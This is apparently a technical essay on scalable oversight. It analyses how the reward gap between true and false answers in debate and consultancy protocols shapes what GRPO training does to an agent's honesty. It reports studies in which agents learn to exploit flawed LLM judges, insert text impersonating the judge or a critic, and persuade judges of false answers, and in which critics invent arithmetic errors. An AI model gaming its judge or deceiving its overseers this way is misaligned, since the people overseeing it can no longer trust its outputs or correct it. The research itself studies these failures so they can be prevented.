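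The third experiment gives some support to Roger's view of how persuasion works. Some participants only saw a message naming the supposedly correct answer. Among those who never learned whether their answers were right, the message persuaded people in 25% of cases when the named answer was true and 32% when it was false. In conversation, GPT-4.5 persuaded people of 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones in the first four rounds. True answers were no more plausible without discussion, so their advantage must have come from the discussion. Khan's claim that a lone adviser can argue equally well for either side was wrong here, although people had been very confident about these questions too.

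The same experiment shows that an honest record can make a later lie more persuasive when people know about that record. In the last conversation, GPT-4.5 always argued against an answer that the participant had confidently got right. Among participants who had learned after each of the four earlier rounds whether GPT-4.5 was correct, it talked 67% into the false answer if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Among those who got no feedback, the lie worked 38% of the time after an honest record and 48% after a dishonest one, a difference that was not significant. Each paired run starts with a judge who has no memory, so it measures neither the trust an agent builds up nor what the agent could gain by using that trust to lie.

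The low-confidence results matter most for scalable oversight, because developers want help with questions the judge knows little about. At low confidence, the pooled estimate gives a lone agent an advantage of about 1 point for arguing for the truth, which is close to Khan's prediction for consultancy. An advantage that small would give an agent that picks its own side almost no reason to prefer the true answer, unless the developer can find a reward, such as log odds, that gives more weight to such a small difference in acceptance.

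## Whether the reward gap predicts what training does

A 1-point advantage for telling the truth could be too small to change an agent, or it could make truth-telling a firm habit over thousands of training steps. The result depends on how the training algorithm converts rewards into changes in the agent.

### From a gap to training pressure

Suppose the agent gives the true answer with probability q and the false one otherwise. If q rises slightly, its average reward rises by that amount times the reward gap. Training doesn't adjust q directly, though. A language model calculates scores for its possible outputs and converts them into probabilities, and training adjusts the scores. With two answers, only the difference between their scores matters, and this difference is the log odds of the true answer, log(q ÷ (1 − q)). When it rises slightly, q rises by q(1 − q) times as much. Multiplying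 the two effects gives the slope that training follows:

training pressure = q(1 − q) × reward gap

With a gap of 0.2, the pressure on an agent that is honest half the time is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the agent is honest 99% of the time, the pressure is 0.0099 × 0.2, or about 0.002, roughly 25 times weaker. An agent that nearly always gives the same answer rarely tries the other one, so there are few chances to compare their rewards during training. The pressure is also about 0.002 when the agent lies 99% of the time, so a protocol that rewards honesty can take a long time to make that agent honest.

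A gap of −0.2 produces the same pressure in the opposite direction. With this gap, an agent that starts 99% honest takes about eight times as long to fall to 50% as one that starts at 90%. So if an honest agent stays honest through a short training run, that is weak evidence that the protocol rewards honesty.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer derive a more general version, which biologists know as the Price equation, in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026). Each training step multiplies the probability of every output by some factor. The change in how often a model shows a trait is the covariance between the trait and this factor. For a yes-or-no trait such as honesty, the covariance is q(1 − q) times the difference between the average factors for honest and dishonest outputs, where q is the probability of an honest output before the step. The equation holds whatever the reward was meant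 to encourage, so a model can become less honest because dishonest answers happen to have another feature that the judge rewards.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model answering arithmetic questions that each came with a suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers and tracked how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model. The covariance closely matched the changes they measured. However, it cannot predict those changes in advance, because the factors are known only after the training step.

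### Dividing rewards by their spread

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with other answers to the same question. The agent writes a group of answers, often eight, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

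Suppose four answers in a group are true and receive a reward of 0.7, and four are false and receive 0.5. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the rewards were 0.61 and 0.59, the gap would shrink from 0.2 to 0.02, but the standard deviation would also shrink to 0.01, so the advantages would still be +1 and −1. When all true answers receive one reward and all false answers another, the advantages in GRPO depend only on the sign of the gap and on q.

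A group in which every answer earns the same reward produces no update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the size of the update as how much rewards differ within the group. If an agent is honest 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight contain no false answer. The average update size is then about 0.03, compared with 0.46 for an agent that is honest half the time.

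Rewards usually also vary for reasons unrelated to honesty. The judge may be inconsistent, and some wordings persuade better than others. If this noise has the same standard deviation for true and false answers, the pressure in a large group is approximately

pressure = q(1 − q) × gap ÷ √(noise² + q(1 − q) × gap²)

| Gap | Noise | No division, q = 0.5 | GRPO, q = 0.5 | GRPO, q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
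| 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.007 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.007 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0007 |

When rewards are noisy, the pressure depends on the ratio of the gap to the noise. A gap of 0.02 with noise of 0.03 creates the same pressure as a gap of 0.2 with noise of 0.3. Averaging several verdicts on each answer, as the Google DeepMind researchers did, increases the pressure by reducing the noise, even though the average gap stays the same.

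To predict what GRPO will do, an experimenter therefore has to repeat each half of a paired run on the same question and report how much the rewards vary. This differs from the variation between questions, which determines the margin of error of a benchmark's average gap. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a model's developers used the ratio for forecasting. They combined how often a behaviour occurred before reinforcement learning with how many within-group standard deviations its reward was above the alternatives. After fitting one constant to a single training run, they could more accurately predict how behaviours would change.

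GRPO also changes how much each question counts. Suppose the gap is +0.1 on 80% of questions and −0.6 on the other 20%, and the agent can't tell them apart. The average gap is −0.04, so an algorithm that keeps the size of each gap pushes the agent towards lying. Without noise, GRPO weights every question equally, so the agent becomes more honest. For such an agent trained with GRPO, the share of questions with a positive gap predicts the direction of training better than the average gap does.

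If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, dividing by the spread of rewards never reverses the direction of training on a single question. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO then maximises a quantity that always rises with the probability of success. With graded rewards, the direction can reverse. Suppose the false answer always earns 0.6, while the true answer earns 0.9 in 40% of attempts and 0.5 in the rest. The true answer earns more on average (0.66) but loses 60% of direct comparisons. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Training would therefore favour the false answer in this example.

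The division can also magnify a trivial preference. When every answer in a group fails, a tiny extra term in the reward may account for all the variation, and GRPO scales that variation up as if it were a large difference in reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that for agents that rarely succeed at long tasks, this division alone determined whether training was catastrophic or benign.

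### Training with a known gap

In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues directly tested whether the sign of the gap predicts what training does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems. They used tests to determine whether each program was correct, then changed some of the verdicts at random. This let them set the share of correct programs that earned a reward (a) and the share of incorrect programs that did (f). They therefore also controlled the reward gap, a − f, which they call Youden's index, a name from medical statistics.

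Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| Reward gap (a − f) | a | f | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% |

A negative gap almost destroyed the model's ability, a gap of zero changed little, and larger positive gaps produced larger improvements. The theory predicts that any positive gap eventually leads to the same result and that a smaller one only takes longer. The runs lasted 1,410 steps, too few to confirm this.

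The two versions with a gap of 0.3 gave different results, and the spread of their rewards may explain part of the difference. When most programs fail, rewards are rare and each one stands out more. If every problem had the average success rate, training pressure would start about 25% stronger in the version that rewarded no incorrect programs.

### Which flaw the agent finds first

In this experiment, every incorrect program was equally likely to be rewarded. Real judges reject most wrong answers but regularly accept certain kinds, so the outcome depends on which kinds the agent tries. Lyu, Zhao and Qin tried to predict this before training in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026).

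The researchers studied 14 kinds of response that make no attempt to solve the problem but that some judges accept anyway. Seven judge models compared answers from the agent, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a reference answer. For each judge, the researchers measured the false-positive rate of each kind of response on 471 mathematics problems. They also measured the agent's propensity for each kind, which is the share of its responses that used it. The agent almost never produced such responses by itself, so the researchers fine-tuned it on data that contained them at different rates.

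They then did 36 GRPO runs in which the judge's verdict was the only reward. In 12 of them, the agent learned to exploit at least one flaw. The researchers multiplied propensity by false-positive rate to get what they call exposure. If an agent tries a flaw in 2% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the agent gets about three undeserved rewards in a training step of 256 responses. In all 12 runs, the flaw that the agent exploited first had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in six of them and the highest propensity in two.

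The next table uses the 24 runs with the four main judges. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited flaw above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score calculated before training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Propensity × (false-positive rate − average acceptance) ÷ spread | 0.993 |
| Propensity × false-positive rate (exposure) | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 |
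| Propensity alone | 0.847 |
| Static accuracy | 0.379 |

The result for static accuracy looks worse than it is. A judge has one accuracy figure for each pool of questions, so the score can differ between judges and pools but is the same for every flaw. Even a score that picked out exactly the seven runs in which exploitation occurred would reach only about 0.86 if it had the same value for all 14 flaws.

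Static accuracy here is also closer to a reward gap than its name suggests. Lyu and colleagues measured it on 1,000 of the agent's own answers, half of them right and half wrong. With an even split, accuracy and the average gap can each be calculated from the other, so the experiment counts equally against both. Both summarise how the judge treats the agent's ordinary mistakes, and the flaws that training exploited almost never appeared in those mistakes.

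The best score in the table is a reward gap for each flaw. It is the flaw's acceptance rate minus the average for the agent's current responses, divided by the spread and multiplied by propensity. For a rare behaviour, this is almost the same as the GRPO formula derived above, since q(1 − q) is close to q when q is small. The score came from a secondary analysis, and its lead over exposure was small (0.019, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.037).

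Agents exploited flaws only on hard questions because training compares each reward with the group's average. The hard pool contained problems that the agent had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and the easy pool those it had solved in five to seven. Agents exploited flaws in 12 of the 21 hard-pool runs that followed fine-tuning on the flaws, and in none of the 12 easy-pool runs. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard questions and 64% of responses to easy ones. Exploiting a flaw that works half the time therefore earns well above the average on hard questions and less than the average on easy ones. A reward on a hard question also carried about 2.6 times as much advantage as one on an easy question, because fewer responses in the group had earned a reward.

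A paired run can also mislead when problems are hard, because it gives the agent the true answer, while in training the agent has to find it. In two additional runs, the judge was accurate enough that it must have accepted at least 97% of right answers. It accepted the first flaw that the agent exploited on 69% of problems. A paired run would therefore have shown a gap of at least 0.28 in favour of honesty. But the agent solved only about a sixth of the hard problems, and the judge accepted about 22% of its responses, so the flaw earned much more than the agent's usual responses did.

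Exposure predicts only which flaw the agent exploits first. In six runs the agent later exploited a second flaw, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first. Once most responses in a group exploit the first flaw, the group's average reward approaches that flaw's acceptance rate. Training can then reinforce only responses that the judge accepts even more often, and only if the agent still tries them. Propensity therefore matters most early in training, after which the judge's acceptance rate becomes more important.

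A model's propensity to try a good behaviour also limits whether training can teach it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues trained very small language models on puzzles in which the right action was sometimes rare. Each model learned the action everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups in which the action would win. About 35 such groups gave a model a 50% chance of learning it, though this threshold changed with the training settings. A protocol with a large positive gap may therefore fail to teach honesty to an agent that almost never tries it.

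Lyu and colleagues also used exposure to predict which flaw would spread first in ten further runs, before running them. The predictions were correct in all six runs in which they had added only two flaws to the fine-tuning data, and in three of the four runs in which they blocked one flaw. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted flaw 30% of the time and the agent's average response 26% of the time, so the flaw had almost no advantage and did not spread. The evidence is limited to one small agent and 14 known flaws, all of which the researchers had to teach it first. The agent also did not have to argue for anything, and persuasive arguments for false answers may spread differently.

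### How deeply training fools a judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied mistakes that look more like ordinary false answers. Wang trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, which the 2025 benchmark also used. The judges were asked whether each solution was correct, without being given a reference answer, and the reward was based on how strongly they favoured "yes" over "no". Most of the wrong solutions that the judges accepted were fluent and confident but had a wrong plan or an arithmetic error.

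Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the same statistic as the AUROC above. Here it is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. He then measured how much the judge's false positive rate rose during training, as a fraction of the largest rise possible. If a judge accepted 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, the rate rose 40 points out of a possible 80, so the fraction was one half.

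Across 12 combinations of agent and judge, judges tended to be fooled less deeply when the AUC was higher. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. That interval is probably too narrow, since many of the combinations shared an agent or a judge. Late in training, the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, still accepted about half of wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%.

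AUC was far from a perfect predictor of what training did. With the smaller agent, three judges had almost the same AUC (between 0.83 and 0.84), but training used up 67% of the room with one and 82% and 85% with the others. Wang also made predictions for three new judges before seeing their results. He had chosen a different predictor because it did best on the earlier judges, and it ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly. AUC ranked all three pairs correctly, but a random ordering would do the same one time in six, so the test was inconclusive.

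AUC is closer to a reward gap than to plain accuracy because it compares how the judge treats right and wrong answers, however many of each there are. A judge that always agrees with the agent has an AUC of 0.5, whatever its accuracy. If a judge only accepts or rejects, counting ties as half gives

AUC = ½ + ½ × (a − f)

This is also the formula for accuracy when a coin toss assigns the positions. For graded scores, AUC depends on the gap relative to the noise. If the judge's scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, a gap of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives an AUC of 0.68, and so does a gap of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.03. GRPO also treats these two cases alike. Under the same assumptions, the best AUC in the experiment, 0.885, corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations, and the worst, 0.677, to about 0.65.

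AUC still differs from a paired run in two ways. It compares answers to different questions, so it reflects how hard the questions are as well as how well the judge tells true answers from false ones. It also covers the agent's natural mistakes rather than false answers the agent was told to defend.

The same experiment contradicts the prediction that any positive gap leads to improvement. At the threshold Wang chose, one of the weaker judges initially accepted 80% of the smaller agent's right answers and 43% of its wrong ones, a gap of 0.37. After 150 training steps, the agent's accuracy on new problems had fallen from 33% to 2%, and the judge accepted almost everything it wrote. When errors were random, a gap of 0.3 was enough for Rad and colleagues to improve their model. A real judge's errors follow patterns, and the agent can move towards the wrong answers that the judge is most likely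 to accept. The initial gap is based on the judge's average acceptance rate for the agent's first mistakes, so it is a poor guide to how often the judge will accept later ones.

The judge's reward caused only part of the lack of progress in these experiments. No combination of agent and judge improved accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points. When Wang based the reward on the true answers instead, the larger agent gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one had no detectable gain.

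### Accurate judges that teach slowly

A judge can rank answers perfectly and still give the agent little incentive to change. Suppose one judge gives every true answer a probability of 0.51 and every false one 0.49. A second judge gives the true answer 0.9 and the false one 0.1 on 80% of questions, and reverses them on the rest. If the agent's reward is the probability itself, the average gap between true and false answers is 0.02 with the first judge and 0.48 with the second. Unless training divides rewards by their spread, the incentive to be truthful is on average 24 times as strong with the second judge, even though it is wrong on 20% of questions.

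Razin, Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They define a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks correctly, and compare this with its reward variance, which measures how far apart it places the outputs that the agent is likely to produce. With two possible answers and no noise,

reward variance = q(1 − q) × gap²

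so the variance is small when the gap is small or the agent nearly always gives the same answer. The researchers show that low variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. Their lower bound on the training time becomes ten times as long when the variance falls by a factor of 1,000.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models, and used a separate, stronger reward model as the "true" reward. One of the reward models ranked every pair of outputs as the true reward did, but gave them scores that were closer together. Its scores had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary reward model that ranked only 66% of the language model's output pairs correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward more slowly than training with the less accurate ones.

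| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in true reward after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the agent's own outputs | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' outputs | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations partly reflect the deliberately squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues say the relationship between accuracy and progress can differ in other sets of reward models. They also consider accuracy valuable, because less accurate reward models tend to eventually send training in the wrong direction. In another of their experiments, training with the highest-variance reward model increased that model's reward the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise too.

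Reward variance measures only how strongly training pushes the model, while the sign of the reward gap also shows whether the push is toward true or false answers. A judge that confidently prefers false answers produces high variance and a large negative gap. The gap is therefore the better single measure for honesty, provided the training algorithm preserves its size, as the one in the researchers' main experiments did. GRPO would cancel the effect of shrinking all rewards by the same factor, because it divides by their standard deviation, which shrinks by that factor too.

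Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model for one language model was not the best for another. Reward variance depends on what the agent is likely to say, so the same judge can give clearly different scores to one agent's usual answers and almost equal scores to another's. A reward gap also depends on both the agent and the judge, so a developer who changes either one has to measure it again.

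### When to rely on the gap

The average reward gap can predict the effect of training better than accuracy does when the accuracy figure comes from an agent that is mostly right, or when the reward is graded. The two predict equally well when a coin toss assigns the positions and acceptance earns a reward of 1.

The gap predicts the direction of training only if the agent can produce both answers and tries each often enough. Two-option questions make this easy, since the agent only has to pick a side. On open-ended problems that the agent usually gets wrong, it is more useful to compare the false answer's reward with the average reward of the agent's current answers, as in the best score of Lyu and colleagues. The false answers in the test must also resemble the ones the agent would find during training. The 2025 benchmark used one prepared false answer per question, which may not be the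 one the judge finds most convincing.

When several false answers compete, predicting which one will spread requires a separate reward gap for each and the agent's propensity to give it. Accuracy and an average gap are not enough. Even then, the prediction fails for any falsehood the experimenter didn't think to include. Predictions made before training also become outdated if the agent gets better at persuading the judge, because this changes the gap.

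None of these experiments used paired runs to measure the gap for debate or consultancy and then trained an agent under the same protocol. Rad and colleagues came closest to controlling the gap, but they used random errors and no arguments. A direct test could use the same agent and judge under several protocols, record each question's gap and noise, then train the agent under each protocol and check whether it becomes less honest on the questions where the measured gap was negative.

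## How the result depends on the course of training

The reward in any single run depends on how the conversation goes, but repeating the measurement removes most of this variation. The gap between the rewards for true and false positions also changes as training changes the agent. A forecast based on this gap relies on it staying fixed for a given agent, judge and question, so the forecast can become wrong during training even if it was correct when the experimenter made it.

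### Conversations that drift apart

The two halves of a paired run in a consultancy differ only in the assigned position until the agent sends its first message, but soon almost everything differs. In the loaves example, a judge who hears the case for 35 might ask to see the subtraction, while a judge who hears the case for 45 might ask which day was busier. Each reply prompts a different follow-up, and in debate the opponent adapts too. Using the same random seed for both halves doesn't keep them comparable, because the models are continuing different texts.

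The gap in reward measures the total effect of assigning the agent a true or false position, including everyone's reactions to it. Giving the judge a fixed list of questions would measure only the effect of the agent's arguments when the questions stay the same. That figure is easier to interpret, but a forecast of training needs the total effect, because the judge will also react to the agent during training. If she thinks of her best question only after hearing a false argument, a fixed list leaves out part of what lowers the reward for lying.

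Suppose the judge always ends at a probability of 0.9 when the agent defends 35. When it defends 45, half the time she asks which day was busier, the agent contradicts itself, and she ends at 0.2. Otherwise she asks something harmless and ends at 0.9. If the reward is the probability, a single paired run gives a gap of either 0.7 or 0, and the expected gap is 0.35. Sixteen repeats give a standard error of about 0.09, and a hundred give about 0.04. With log scores, the experimenter has to convert each run into a reward before averaging, which gives a gap of 0.75. Averaging the probabilities first would give 0.49.

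Repetition can't show which message made the difference. To find out, an experimenter can have the models continue the same partial conversation many times. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained debaters this way. They picked a turn at random, held everything before it fixed, sampled several responses at that turn and continued each one to a verdict. The spread of rewards shows how much that turn matters, given what came before. However, the method only compares continuations under one assigned position. It can't compare the two halves of a paired run, because they share only the question and have no common conversation to branch from.

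Repetition can also miss routes that the agent rarely takes. If one opening in 200 makes the judge certain of 45, twenty repeats have a 90% chance of missing it. A training run that samples hundreds of thousands of responses will almost certainly include it and may reinforce it.

### When practice changes the reward

An agent that often defends false answers may get better at it. In the following example, whose numbers are invented and come from no published source, an honest answer always earns 0.7. A dishonest one earns 0.5 plus 0.4 times d, the share of the agent's recent answers that were dishonest. The gap is then

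reward gap = 0.7 − (0.5 + 0.4 × d) = 0.2 − 0.4 × d

| Share of dishonest answers practised (d) | Reward for dishonesty | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 25% | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 45% | 0.68 | +0.02 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| 75% | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 100% | 0.90 | −0.20 |

With the same judge and the same rules, an agent that starts out giving dishonest answers 45% of the time and one that starts at 55% finish at opposite extremes. The first earns slightly more by being honest, so training makes it lie less. It then gets less practice at lying, which increases the advantage of honesty and the effect of further training. The second agent earns slightly more by lying, so the same process makes it increasingly dishonest.

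The dishonest agent finishes with a higher reward than the honest one (0.9 against 0.7), so a developer who watched only the reward would think its training had gone better. A lenient judge in the first few hundred steps could push the share of lies past one half, and restoring the stricter judge afterwards would not bring it back down. Once the agent always lies, the developer would have to add more than 0.2 to the reward for honesty before training would move the agent back toward honesty.

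In this simple version, a paired run with the agent that is about to be trained still gives the right forecast, because the gap never changes sign on the way to either extreme. The forecast fails if the experimenter measured an earlier, less practiced version of the agent. It can also fail if skill carries over from one kind of question to another.

Suppose lying always earns more on 60% of the training questions because the judge is so easy to fool on them. The formula above applies to the other 40%, with d measured over the agent's answers to all questions. An agent that starts out dishonest 10% of the time has a gap of +0.16 on that 40%. Training then teaches it to lie on every question where the judge is easy to fool, which raises d to at least 0.6 and lowers the gap on the other questions to −0.04 or lower. The reward on those other questions now favours dishonesty, although training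 will be slow to increase lying there if the agent has almost stopped doing it. If the judge had been easy to fool on only 40% of the questions, the gap on the rest would have stayed positive.

Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes a general framework with the same elements, in which highly rewarded behaviours become more skilful and strengthen the motivation behind them, and both effects carry over to similar tasks. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the AI safety group Geodesic studies how the starting point affects reinforcement learning, with "rich-get-richer dynamics" as one of three main ideas. Both works offer ways of thinking about training rather than measurements of it.

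*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a small project by Zhong (2026), gives evidence that runs can diverge. Zhong trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times, mostly on questions about itself, and let the model choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. The runs used the same prompts in the same order, with two wordings of the request for a reward. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, one kind spoke like a party loyalist, and others just said that their answers deserved full marks. This shows that small random differences can grow, but not that they would in a debate, because a model that sets its own reward has a much tighter feedback loop than an agent facing a fixed judge.

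*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single direction in the space of weight changes accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning, and that this direction develops steadily enough to extrapolate. A developer could use such a forecast to shorten training. But the finding concerns gains in reasoning, and a steady trend in the early steps would not show whether the gap between rewards for true and false positions changes sign later.

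### Training with and without a critic

In the Google DeepMind experiment with competition mathematics, Kenton and colleagues followed an agent and its judge through full training runs. They trained the agent, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and kept the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, unchanged. At first the agent solved slightly fewer problems than the judge could, but it soon solved more.

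In the runs with a critic, the same model also learned to attack its own solutions. It read a solution, wrote a short critique, and earned one minus the solver's reward. The researchers assigned no positions, so they did not measure a reward gap.

| What determined the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
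| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the performance gap between the judge alone and the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak for many more steps instead of falling as the reward rose. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the 2.1-point gain, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training. They pooled three runs without a critic and four with one. They warn that their statistics overstate how certain the comparison is, because several solutions to the same problem are not independent.

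They measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. It fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one. The coefficient is closely related to the gap for an agent that earns 1 for acceptance:

MCC = (a − f) × √(c(1 − c) ÷ (s(1 − s)))

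As before, a and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, c is the share of solutions that are correct (accuracy), and s is the share that the judge accepts (acceptance). If accuracy falls towards one half while acceptance climbs further above one half, the square root in the MCC formula gets larger, so MCC would rise if a − f stayed the same. Without a critic, accuracy and acceptance moved this way after the peak, yet MCC fell, so a − f must have shrunk by an even larger proportion than MCC did. Because a − f is calculated from the agent's own right and wrong answers, it also reflects how hard the problems were.

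The agent's tactics help explain the decline. Without a critic, it learned to insert remarks that appeared to come from the judge or from a critic. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did at 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A paired run before training would have used arguments from an agent that had not yet learned to impersonate others, so it could have shown a healthy gap.

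In the runs with a critic, the agent did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, which it did often at first but rarely later, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution.

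Comparison alone did not have the same benefit. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions from separate attempts and asked for the better one, the agent learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw a single solution. Khan's case for debate relies on the judge seeing both sides, but in this experiment a second text helped only if it responded to the first.

The researchers also tested a weaker judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, quality held up best when the solver could reply to the critique, less well with the critique alone, and worst with no critic. With the reply, accuracy almost matched that of the standard judge with a critique. The weaker judge's quality started lower but declined at a similar rate. Comparing protocols only before training shows the starting level but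 not the rate of decline, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate may matter more.

### Agents told to answer wrongly

In another set of runs, the researchers instructed the agent to give a wrong final answer. At first it made unexplained leaps or drew conclusions its working did not support, and its accuracy was far lower than usual. Training still brought it back to a similar peak accuracy under each protocol, and with the standard judge the critic gave about the same protection as before. By late training, the agent behaved as if it had not been given the instruction.

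The results with the weakened judge were less clear. Without a critic, the agent spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, then began to exploit the judge. When the researchers also told the critic to mislead the judge, the critic invented arithmetic errors, and training did not stop this. The judge often believed the critic, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary critic.

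These results are compatible with the feedback-loop example, even though agents that started out giving wrong answers ended up giving right ones. The instruction to answer wrongly made the agents willing to do so but gave them no practice at being persuasive. Their early wrong answers were clumsy, and solving the problem was an easier way to earn reward. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test and leave tests of agents that have learned to misbehave through training to later work. Such an agent would be more like the one in the example, which starts with 55% dishonest answers.

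The recovery also shows that arguing persuasively takes skill, whether the claim is true or false. In a side experiment, the researchers froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to persuade.

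### Why the critic needed a word limit

Debate kept the judge reliable only after the researchers restricted the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, kept the game balanced. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training with current models when the players are unrestricted.

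Catching falsehoods is not enough to create an incentive for honesty. If the critic always wins, the judge rejects every solution and never accepts a wrong one, but right answers receive no more reward than wrong ones, so the reward gap is zero. The 150-word limit on critiques also has a drawback, because a subtle error can take longer to explain, and some critiques that would have helped the judge no longer fit.

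The critic also had to be trained along with the solver. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, debate did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. A gap measured against an untrained opponent may therefore be weak evidence about a protocol in which the opponent learns. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, also made the solver more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections. The agent in that experiment could solve most of its easier problems before training, so the two experiments are hard to compare.

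### Measuring again during training

The gap at the start of training describes only the first step. Soubki and colleagues calculate the total change in a trait by adding up the covariances from every step, so if the gap changes during training, the first measurement gives only one term in that sum.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the paired runs at checkpoints, which are copies of the agent that developers save during training. The experimenter would use the same judge and questions each time and keep the questions out of the training data. Using the same prepared false answers allows a fair comparison over time, but the agent at each checkpoint needs to write new arguments for them, because a trick such as impersonating the judge will appear only if the current agent is free to argue in its own way. Adding wrong answers that the agent gave in training would help to cover falsehoods that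 nobody thought of.

With 100 questions, two assigned positions and eight repeats, one checkpoint requires 1,600 conversations and ten require 16,000. A training run of 1,000 steps with 256 responses per step produces 256,000 responses, so if a conversation takes as much compute as a training response, measuring ten checkpoints adds about 6% to the run's compute. This is practical when the judge is a model. If a person needed ten minutes for each conversation, one checkpoint would take about 267 hours. Using 50 questions and no repeats would reduce this to about 17 hours, but the result would be far less precise.

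Frequent checkpoints early in training, with extra ones whenever the reward rises unusually fast, are probably better than evenly spaced ones. In the mathematics experiment, impersonation had spread to 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. Measuring at every tenth of the run would have produced only two results before that point.

In debate, the opponent also changes during training, so a smaller gap could mean that the agent has become better at defending falsehoods or that its opponent has become worse at refuting them. Kenton and colleagues separated these possibilities by having solvers from one point in training face critics from slightly earlier and later points. The solver kept improving against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved against a fixed solver until about 25%. Paired runs could use the same grid of old and new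 opponents, but this would require several more measurements per checkpoint.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI devised a behavioural test of whether a model cares about pleasing its grader. They teach versions of a model from different stages of training what the grader wants and what somebody else wants, then observe whom each version tries to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3, whose developers had published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

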